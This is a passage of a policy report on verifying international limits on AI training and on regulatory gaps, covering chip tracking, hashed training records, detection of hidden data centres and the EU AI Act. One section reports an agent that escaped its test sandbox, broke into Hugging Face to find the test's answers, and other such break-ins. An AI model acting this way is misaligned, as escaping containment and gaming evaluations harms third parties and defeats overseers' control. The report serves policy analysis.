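The other three layers depend on people, and a large training project involves many. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 names 287 contributors, not counting Microsoft's staff, and Google DeepMind's paper on Gemini names 1,254. Baker and colleagues suggest regular private meetings between employees and inspectors, so that a potential whistleblower doesn't stand out by asking for one. Governments could also pay for information. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), acknowledges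 that other countries might see this as paying their citizens to defect.

Researchers need safeguards when inspectors interview them. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that a researcher's home country might oversee the interview to prevent misconduct. That would protect the researcher from the inspectors, but it might also frighten a researcher who had something to report about the home government.

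Intelligence agencies can monitor another country without its permission, and the IAEA has often learned of nuclear violations from them rather than through its own work. But agencies are reluctant to reveal their sources, so other countries may have to accept their claims without seeing all the evidence. All three layers could also weaken as AI agents take over more of the research, because fewer people will know enough to expose a secret project.

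### One declared run from start to finish

Suppose a lab is about to train the example model from earlier on its ten thousand chips, and an agreement requires it to declare any run above 10^25 FLOP.

A lab would first register every chip with its serial number, owner and location. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, would then have inspectors visit the data centre, count the chips and install cameras to check that none are removed. Location verification could do some of this remotely. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for data centres, because only a few companies make the chips, while developers can spread a training run over many sites.

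Before training starts, the lab declares a run of 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP that will last 69 days. During the run, the lab saves the model's weights every ten minutes, say, along with the data and code used in that interval. This divides the run into about 10,000 segments. Network taps separately record the traffic.

Under the design in *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, the inspectors receive only a signed hash of each of these records, which is a short string of characters computed from the record. If the lab changed a single number in a record, the hash would no longer match. Nobody can reconstruct a record from its hash, so the lab can hand over the hashes during training and keep the records to itself.

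The inspectors then choose 100 segments at random. The lab brings the records for those segments into a secure room, where a separate computer confirms that the hashes match. The computer starts from the saved weights, repeats ten minutes of training, and compares its result with the next weights the lab saved. Different computers round numbers slightly differently, so the two countries have to agree beforehand how close the results must be.

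The chance that the sample contains at least one false segment is

P = 1 − (1 − f)^n

where f is the share of segments that are false and n is the number the inspectors check. If 3% are false, checking 100 gives a 95% chance of drawing at least one. If only 1% are false, the chance falls to 63%. This equals the chance of catching the lab only if recomputing a false segment always exposes it, and researchers are still working on tests to make that true. Checking 100 segments takes about 1% of the compute of the original run, so a cluster of 500 similar chips could do it in two weeks.

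Finally, the inspectors compare the results with the declaration. The saved weights show the number of parameters and the records show the number of tokens, which together confirm the 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. The inspectors also have to account for the rest of the chips' time. If they are reviewing 90 days, the lab has to explain what the chips did in the other 21, which is enough time for another 7 × 10^24 FLOP. Records of customers' queries might account for those days, or power readings might show that the chips were idle.

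If something doesn't match, Baker and colleagues recommend that inspectors first ask for an explanation. They could then investigate further, demand more intrusive checks or ask the lab to pause the cluster. If everything matches, the inspectors know that the lab trained the model it declared, but they don't know whether the model is dangerous. To find out, they could run safety tests on the final weights in the same secure room.

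### Keeping secrets from the inspectors

The secure room has to satisfy two governments that expect each other to cheat. In Baker and colleagues' version, the inspectors' side supplies and guards the computers, so it can trust the results. The computers have no internet connection, and the lab's side controls the space around them, supervises the operators and checks everything that leaves. It might let out only a single answer, "consistent" or "inconsistent".

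*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, which MIRI hosts, treats zero-knowledge proofs as a backup. A lab could use these mathematical methods to prove that it had computed a result correctly without showing anyone the data, but they are not yet practical enough to be the main plan.

Harack argues in *AI Verification* (2026) that tools like these could make rules on AI credible without requiring states or companies to expose their secrets. Daley is more doubtful in *Proving the Negative* (2026), because even very limited reports reveal something when they accumulate. The dates of a lab's training runs show how fast it works, and chip failures show how reliable a country's computing is. A rival could store these reports and analyse them years later with better AI. Daley therefore wants the inspected country to be able to check what inspectors collected and kept,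 but thinks no one has shown that this would work against a state.

A secure room for inspections protects a model's weights well on paper, but an agreement can't work unless inspectors learn roughly how many chips a country has and how heavily it uses them. A government that considers those numbers a military secret will object however good the room is.

### What carries over from nuclear safeguards

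Data centre inspections could work much like nuclear inspections. Countries declare their nuclear facilities, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks the designs during construction for hidden rooms or pipes. Inspectors could check a data centre in the same way for a room that might hold a second cluster. The IAEA also uses cameras that show whether someone has tampered with them, and representatives of the inspected country accompany nuclear inspectors.

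AI chips also resemble nuclear material in being hard to make. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) points out that computing power is measurable and that few companies have enough of it. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that one company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced logic chips, three make the high-bandwidth memory, and one, ASML, makes the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors could therefore follow new chips from the factory if the countries that host these companies took part.

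The comparison fails for the finished product because, unlike plutonium, a model's weights can be copied by anyone who has them, and inspectors could never be sure they had found every copy. Daley notes that if inspectors discover a forbidden run only after someone has copied the model, they have learned about it too late to give a warning. They would therefore have to check our example lab during the 69 days, taking samples every week or so rather than at the end.

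AI chips also have far more uses than a missile silo. Daley cites the arms-control scholars Vaynman and Volpe, who contrast missile silos with fermenters, which can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons. An AI cluster is somewhere in between. It is big and stays in one place, like a silo, but it may serve paying customers and the army on the same day. Smaller devices are an even harder problem, and Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules for AI in mobile devices such as weapons.

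### The chance of finding a hidden site

Satellites can probably find an undisguised data centre down to a power capacity of about 10 megawatts, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. That is enough for roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, so the cluster in our example is at the limit. Their estimate relies on a program that identifies data centres in satellite images, which found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below. Smaller sites have cooling equipment like that of ordinary commercial buildings, and they employ fewer people who might talk.

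The estimate rests on one small open study, so intelligence agencies may do better. It also assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten think even a hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents can't be ruled out, though the upper end would be difficult to conceal.

Inspectors can also start from sales records. Of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to the company that owned them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that much of the remainder could be traced too, which would leave about a million chips, or 5%, unaccounted for. Most of those probably belong to ordinary smaller companies rather than to anyone running a secret data centre.

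The AI Futures Project, an American non-profit, is more optimistic. In July 2026 it published a proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. Under the proposal, the United States and China would move nearly all AI chips into data centres that both can inspect. *Introducing Plan A*, an essay by a contributor to the proposal, gives its estimate that the two governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips. The estimate assumes that both governments cooperate and open their manufacturers' customer records, which may be why it is so high.

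Even 1.5% of China's estimated 2.5 to 2.8 million H100-equivalents would be about 40,000. If they all worked on one job at the speed assumed earlier, they could perform about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, which is above California's threshold and well beyond the largest Chinese run known in October. The AI Futures Project replies that a secret project like this would fall behind, needing more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, because the open projects would have vastly more chips. That argument depends on how much the secret project could learn from everyone else's research.

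*additional research for plan a*, a follow-up discussion, gives a median estimate of 1.5 million H100-equivalents for a secret project, before allowing for the chance that someone detects it. That is more than half of China's estimated total today, so the estimate presumably refers to a future with many more chips. Even supporters of the plan have not settled how many chips would remain hidden.

### How long would it take to build?

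Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras almost immediately if governments let them in. Scher and Thiergart emphasise that physical access can often replace technology that doesn't exist yet. They also favour limiting the speed of the connections between groups of chips. For example, a group of 128 chips might have fast internal links and an outside link that is fast enough to answer users' questions but too slow for the group to take part efficiently in a large training run. Inspectors would then need to check the cables but wouldn't have to see any code.

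More advanced equipment would take longer, and estimates differ mainly because they cover different things. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one type of secure monitoring processor in less than two years and then add it to existing chips. *Introducing Plan A* estimates that the technology to monitor declared data centres would take one to two years. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) estimates six to eight years or more for the most critical features inside chips, because it includes about four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. An agreement signed next year would therefore have to rely on inspectors, cameras and retrofitted devices.

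Nobody can reliably estimate the cost of the whole system before choosing its parts. Precise accounting might require a sensor or tap for each of several million chips. Using one per server rack would be much cheaper but less precise. Research funding has been tiny compared with the $120 billion for replacing chips. Baker and colleagues list $4.1 million in 2024 grants for one leading type of monitoring device.

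### Tampering, smaller runs and political will

A government that wanted to tamper with the monitoring equipment would have excellent engineers and physical control of the building. But MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* points out that it would lack a hacker's usual advantage of being able to fail repeatedly until one attack succeeds, because a country that has promised not to cheat loses if inspectors catch it once. Several layers of checks make getting caught more likely. If the inspectors still can't tell what a cluster is doing, Koopmanschap and Barten would have them shut it down, because a shutdown is easier to verify than what the chips are running.

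This is a good answer as long as being caught has consequences. A government that expects its rival to do nothing but complain can risk being caught several times. False alarms would also be a problem, since a country won't tolerate many shutdowns caused by a faulty meter.

Better training methods are a more serious difficulty because they reduce the compute needed for a given capability, while the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb doesn't fall in this way. If the compute needed fell threefold each year, a model as capable as the example would take only about 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP to train after two years. A thousand chips could do this training in 77 days, in a building a tenth the size that satellites can reliably find.

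Lawmakers could lower the threshold, but then inspectors would have to monitor many more sites. MIRI's draft treaty would ban training above 10^24 FLOP and require monitoring of clusters with as few as 16 H100s, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. Satellites could not detect a cluster that small, so the treaty would depend on tracing nearly every chip. Baker and colleagues accept that no system can hold back a given capability indefinitely. They want inspections to cover the newest and most capable models, so that governments have time to prepare defences before cheaper versions spread. That aim is more modest than a permanent ban and better suited to the technology.

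The lack of political will is the strongest objection at present. Trump has said that a country in the lead doesn't open up to its rivals, and Daley agrees that a leader who expects a lasting advantage has little reason to accept monitoring. But in July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to slow automated AI research through international coordination. The think tank IFP, which cites their letter, recommends that the US use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures.

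Technical progress alone wouldn't settle how much doubt about compliance a government should accept. In early 1963, instruments couldn't always distinguish an underground nuclear test from an earthquake. To enforce a test ban, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year, while the United States wanted seven. Daley notes that neither number came from a seismologist. The treaty they signed that year didn't ban underground tests.

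Scientists from several countries spent two decades developing and testing methods that became part of the monitoring system for the 1996 nuclear test-ban treaty, and they could do much of this work before governments agreed on a ban. AI researchers could also start before there is a treaty. nacicankaya suggests fitting taps to a cluster that only runs finished models. A willing company could host such a trial, and a Chinese laboratory could repeat it.

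## Which development abroad stays unmonitored, and what follows for rules at home?

Much frontier AI work falls outside the rules described so far because legislators wrote them mainly for products. An army, a research team or a company that keeps a model to itself isn't selling anything, so few duties apply. Other gaps come from compute thresholds, people who alter downloaded models, and countries with advanced chips but no frontier rules. Opponents of regulation argue that rules at home only help less supervised rivals. That is a good argument against rules that delay a release for months, but a poor one against rules that only require disclosure.

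### Military and national security work

The EU's AI Act does not apply to AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", in the wording of Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, whether an army or a private contractor does the work. The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion a good deal, because armies also buy ordinary commercial models. Mistral would still have its usual duties for a model it sold to both the public and the French army. The exclusion refers to systems rather than models, so it is less clear whether it covers a large model that a company trains only for an army.

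artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 24* justifies the exclusion partly by the EU treaties, which leave national security to the member states, and partly by international law, which already governs defence. The national security part may not last in its present form. According to Verfassungsblog, a forum on constitutional law, a future court ruling could bring the exception back into line with EU case law, and in practice it is hard to separate national security from public security.

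Article 4(2) of South Korea's AI Basic Act excludes systems developed and used only for defence or security (Future of Privacy Forum, *South Korea’s New AI Framework Act*). A presidential decree specifies which tasks qualify. China's filing rules cover only services for the public, so they don't apply to military models either.

A defence ministry presumably knows what its own contractors build, while foreign governments must rely on intelligence. The danger is that they could mistake an accident for an attack. If a military hacking agent spread beyond its target, the government that built it would have strong reasons to say nothing. In January 2026, 33 South Korean lawmakers from both main parties proposed a separate law on defence AI, according to MLex's *Law to govern AI in defense sector proposed in South Korea* (2026). The law might improve safety inside the Korean military, but it would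 not give other countries any information.

### Research before release

The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Article 2(8) separately excludes research and testing before release. But Article 52 can require a developer to notify the Commission before training ends. This early notice makes sense for a model the developer plans to sell, but it is unclear whether any duty applies yet if the developer has no such plan.

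Chinese regulators deliberately narrowed their generative AI rules. The 2023 draft applied to anyone who "develops and uses" generative AI products to serve the public, but the final version dropped "develops" and expressly exempted research, according to PwC's *China’s Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023).

OpenAI's accident in July 2026 shows what can go wrong at this stage. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* describes how an agent taking a hacking test found an unknown flaw in the software around it, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to look for the test's answers. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 of the agent's actions. Anthropic then reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found the three break-ins it disclosed that month.

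Sources disagree on whether the AI Act covers such accidents. Hardwareluxx reports that experts doubt it applies to tests before release, while a Commission official told Euronews that it can apply if a model breaks out and affects the EU market. The Act's exclusion for testing also doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions, though its drafters probably had planned trials in mind, not escapes. Even if the official is right, the Commission would gain authority over the test only after the accident.

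Incident reporting is uncertain too. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, argues that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face break-in but that the law may not require reports of future accidents. In September a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report on another incident, known as RubyGems, although the AI Office knew of it and was in contact with the company. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles* adds that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it. If European officials have trouble getting formal reports from a company they are in contact with, they are unlikely to hear about a similar accident in a Chinese lab unless it damages someone else's computers.

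### Models that companies keep for themselves

Internal deployment goes beyond testing: the developer puts the unreleased model to work. Kwon and Casper (2026) explain in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that companies often use versions that comply with any request, and may let them change code, start training runs or direct other AI systems. Staff can also adjust these models continuously, so there may be no natural point at which to stop and assess the risk.

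OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) cites a METR estimate from early 2026 that the best internal models were about two months ahead of public ones on average. If Chinese labs hold models back for a similar time, foreign testers are further behind than their reports suggest. CAISI published its results on GLM-5.2 a month after the model's release, and by then Z.ai might have been using it internally for three months.

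The EU's AI Act applies to a *system* once its maker puts it into service, including for the maker's own use, but to a general-purpose *model* only once it is on the market. According to Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory text, a company's model counts as placed on the market if the company builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. A model used for work inside a lab is nearly always part of such a system, with tools and access to files. Kwon and Casper therefore think the Act covers most of these models.

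Under the same recital, the duties also don't apply to a model used for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to a product or service for others, provided that people's rights are unaffected. A regulator could reasonably argue that a model that writes the training code for next year's chatbot is essential to that chatbot, while a company could reasonably reply that it sells the chatbot and not the code. Pistillo favours the argument for coverage but regards the question as open. Neither reading would help much in overseeing a lab in Hangzhou that used a model only in China and had no staff or customers in Europe.

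American state laws mention internal use and require a developer to review its risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but they don't define "extensively". The state receives summaries, not the test data behind them. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill introduced in September 2025, would let the Energy Department request code, training data and weights. Kwon and Casper consider this circular because officials have to know that a model exists before they can request anything about it. They contrast AI companies with American nuclear plants, where government inspectors work on site.

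Some governments have more access to a model than others. In May 2026 Anthropic was sharing Claude Mythos Preview with only selected companies. UK AISI had tested it, but European authorities had very little insight into it, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. No outside government is known to have even this kind of access to models that Chinese companies keep to themselves. A stolen model, a reckless employee or an unnoticed fault passed on to the next model could cause harm before any outside government learned that the model existed.

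### Capable models below the threshold

A compute threshold also becomes less effective as training methods improve. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, as assumed earlier, a capability that first took 10^26 FLOP would after about two years need only as much compute as the EU's threshold, far below California's and South Korea's. South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT considered the American figure when it chose 10^26, according to its *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence*, so Korea's threshold has the same weakness.

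Distillation makes this worse, because a threshold doesn't count the compute another company spent on the stronger model. It also doesn't count the compute a model uses when it answers, and a model that spends longer on each problem can solve harder ones without further training. The EU's Code of Practice partly deals with this by making signatories reassess a model when they give it more computing power or new tools, but only if the model is already in the systemic-risk category.

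GLM-5.3 shows that training compute has become a less reliable guide to a model's capability. It can build complete software exploits, yet Epoch AI estimated in October that no released Chinese model had reached 10^26 FLOP of training compute. Outsiders can test GLM-5.3 because Z.ai published its weights, but they could not test an equally capable model that a smaller lab kept private.

The best proposals test capability as well as compute. The Commission can already do this when it designates a model, and one Korean amendment bill would add such a test. Compute is still worth keeping as a first filter because a developer can estimate it before training starts.

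### Altered copies of open-weight models

Under the European Commission's guidelines, anyone who downloads a model and trains it further becomes responsible for the result if the extra training uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. When the original compute is unknown and can't be estimated, Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* gives the threshold as a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for others. Someone who exceeds the threshold with a systemic-risk model takes on all the duties for such models, including notification, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

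Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) notes that the rule doesn't apply to the original developer, whose later training counts as part of the same model. Moonshot would therefore stay responsible for its own updates to Kimi, however small.

The example model was trained with 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. A third of that is 8 × 10^24, more than twice what DeepSeek used for the main training run of V3. Very few people who adapt a model will use nearly that much compute. The Commission intends this, because otherwise every hospital that tuned a chatbot to its own records would have to document it as a frontier lab would.

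But dangerous changes to a model can be cheap. The House committees cited an estimate of $4,400 to remove most refusals from a Z.ai model. Spent entirely on chips at $2.50 an hour each, running at the speed assumed in earlier examples, that sum would buy about 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP, less than a tenth of the lower substitute figure. Usually only the person who altered the model knows about the change. The committees' proposed standard for recording where models come from would help honest companies trace what they are using, but criminals wouldn't follow it. Testing models before developers publish the weights, to see how easily the safeguards can be removed, would probably do more.

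### Countries with chips but no frontier rules

Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates have large supplies of advanced chips and no known law on frontier models. In November 2025, the United States allowed Humain and G42 to each buy the equivalent of 35,000 GB300s. Even at the much lower chip speed assumed in earlier examples, that many chips could perform about 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, enough to cross California's threshold.

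The Saudi and UAE governments may still know what Humain and G42 are doing. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund owns Humain, and the UAE's national security adviser chairs G42. But a government that wants a company to succeed is not an independent check on it, and has no duty to tell anyone else what it knows. The US government sees the chip sales and some security conditions, though it sees less in the UAE since the July exemption. It could require notice of large training runs as a condition of approving future chip sales, which would be easier than waiting for each country to pass a law.

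| Gap | Who sees it now | Possible harm | Proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military and security work | Home government; perhaps foreign intelligence | An accident mistaken for an attack | Separate defence laws |
| Research before release | The developer; officials after some accidents | A model breaks out of a test | A broad reading of the EU Act |
| Internal use | The developer; some American states, in summary | Theft, misuse, or faults passed to later models | Official access to code and weights |
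| Models below a threshold | Testers, if the model is released; sometimes the home regulator or the EU | Dangerous help from a model with few duties | Designation by capability |
| Altered open-weight models | Usually only whoever altered them | Safeguards removed | Records of a model's origin |
| Countries without frontier rules | Owners and host governments; Washington sees chip sales | Large runs without safety duties | Reporting as a condition of chip approvals |

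### The case that rules at home help rivals

American officials have made this case most forcefully. Vice President JD Vance warned at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that excessive regulation could kill the industry as it was taking off. In May 2025, Senator Ted Cruz argued that the United States should beat China by innovating faster, not by copying European rules. In his December 2025 order against state AI laws, President Trump also described heavy regulation as an obstacle to winning the AI race.

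People make similar arguments in countries that are behind. ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy* (2025), from an American technology think tank, warns that the Korean Act's "blunt regulatory triggers" could misdirect oversight and constrain innovation, though it recommends amending the law rather than scrapping it. Lee's *Draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash over limited scope* (2025) reported that some critics called the Korean rules bad for competitiveness while others called AI "effectively unregulated". The second complaint is closer to the truth for frontier models, since the maximum fine is about $20,000 and the ministry says no system qualifies.

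The claim that rivals are less supervised is also only partly true. China has less oversight of catastrophic risk, but not of public chatbots, which need official acceptance before launch.

The size of the lead helps in judging how much a rule would set developers back. In December, Raschka estimated that the best open-weight model was 93 days behind the best closed one. When the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June, the controls lasted 18 days, or about a fifth of that lead. A compulsory three-month test before every release could use up nearly all of it, if foreign labs kept working and the developer couldn't use the time to improve its next model. Supporters of such a rule would need to explain why the test was worth losing that much of the lead. Publishing a safety framework or reporting an accident takes some staff time but doesn't delay a release by months.

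Some rules may even protect a lead, because a rival could steal the finished model from a company that skimped on security to move faster. The frameworks California requires must cover how a developer secures unreleased model weights, and the EU requires protection against theft.

### The case for acting first

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025 partly because it feared that, without a legal duty, competition would push labs to cut back on safety work and disclosure. As a large company, it can also afford compliance more easily than most. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI has urged the European Commission to use its powers early and concentrate on the few developers of the most capable models (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

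The accidents of 2026 support domestic rules. American labs caused the July break-ins, and the danger would have been the same if China had no AI industry. It is less clear that existing laws would have prevented the break-ins. Most of these laws require companies to describe their precautions and report failures, which does more to help other labs avoid a repeat than to protect the first victim.

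Domestic rules can also reach foreign sellers. The AI Office sent questions to Chinese companies, and the International Trade Administration tells American companies to check whether they comply with Korean law before launching there. Older laws can reach foreign sellers as well. In February 2025, South Korea's privacy regulator announced a suspension of new downloads of DeepSeek's app, according to Future of Privacy Forum. The suspension did not cover DeepSeek's published weights, which Koreans could run without the app. Enforcing rules against companies from powerful countries can also provoke their governments. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, Trump accused the EU of robbing American companies and threatened retaliation.

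Supporters also say countries need domestic rules before they can make an international agreement. This is hard to dispute for incident alerts because, as Paul Triolo points out, companies must first report to their own governments. But governments could negotiate an agreement to limit training before passing the laws it requires. China already has a four-hour reporting rule for serious cybersecurity incidents, while US federal law does not require AI developers to report serious incidents. A federal reporting rule would close this gap with China without conceding anything to it.
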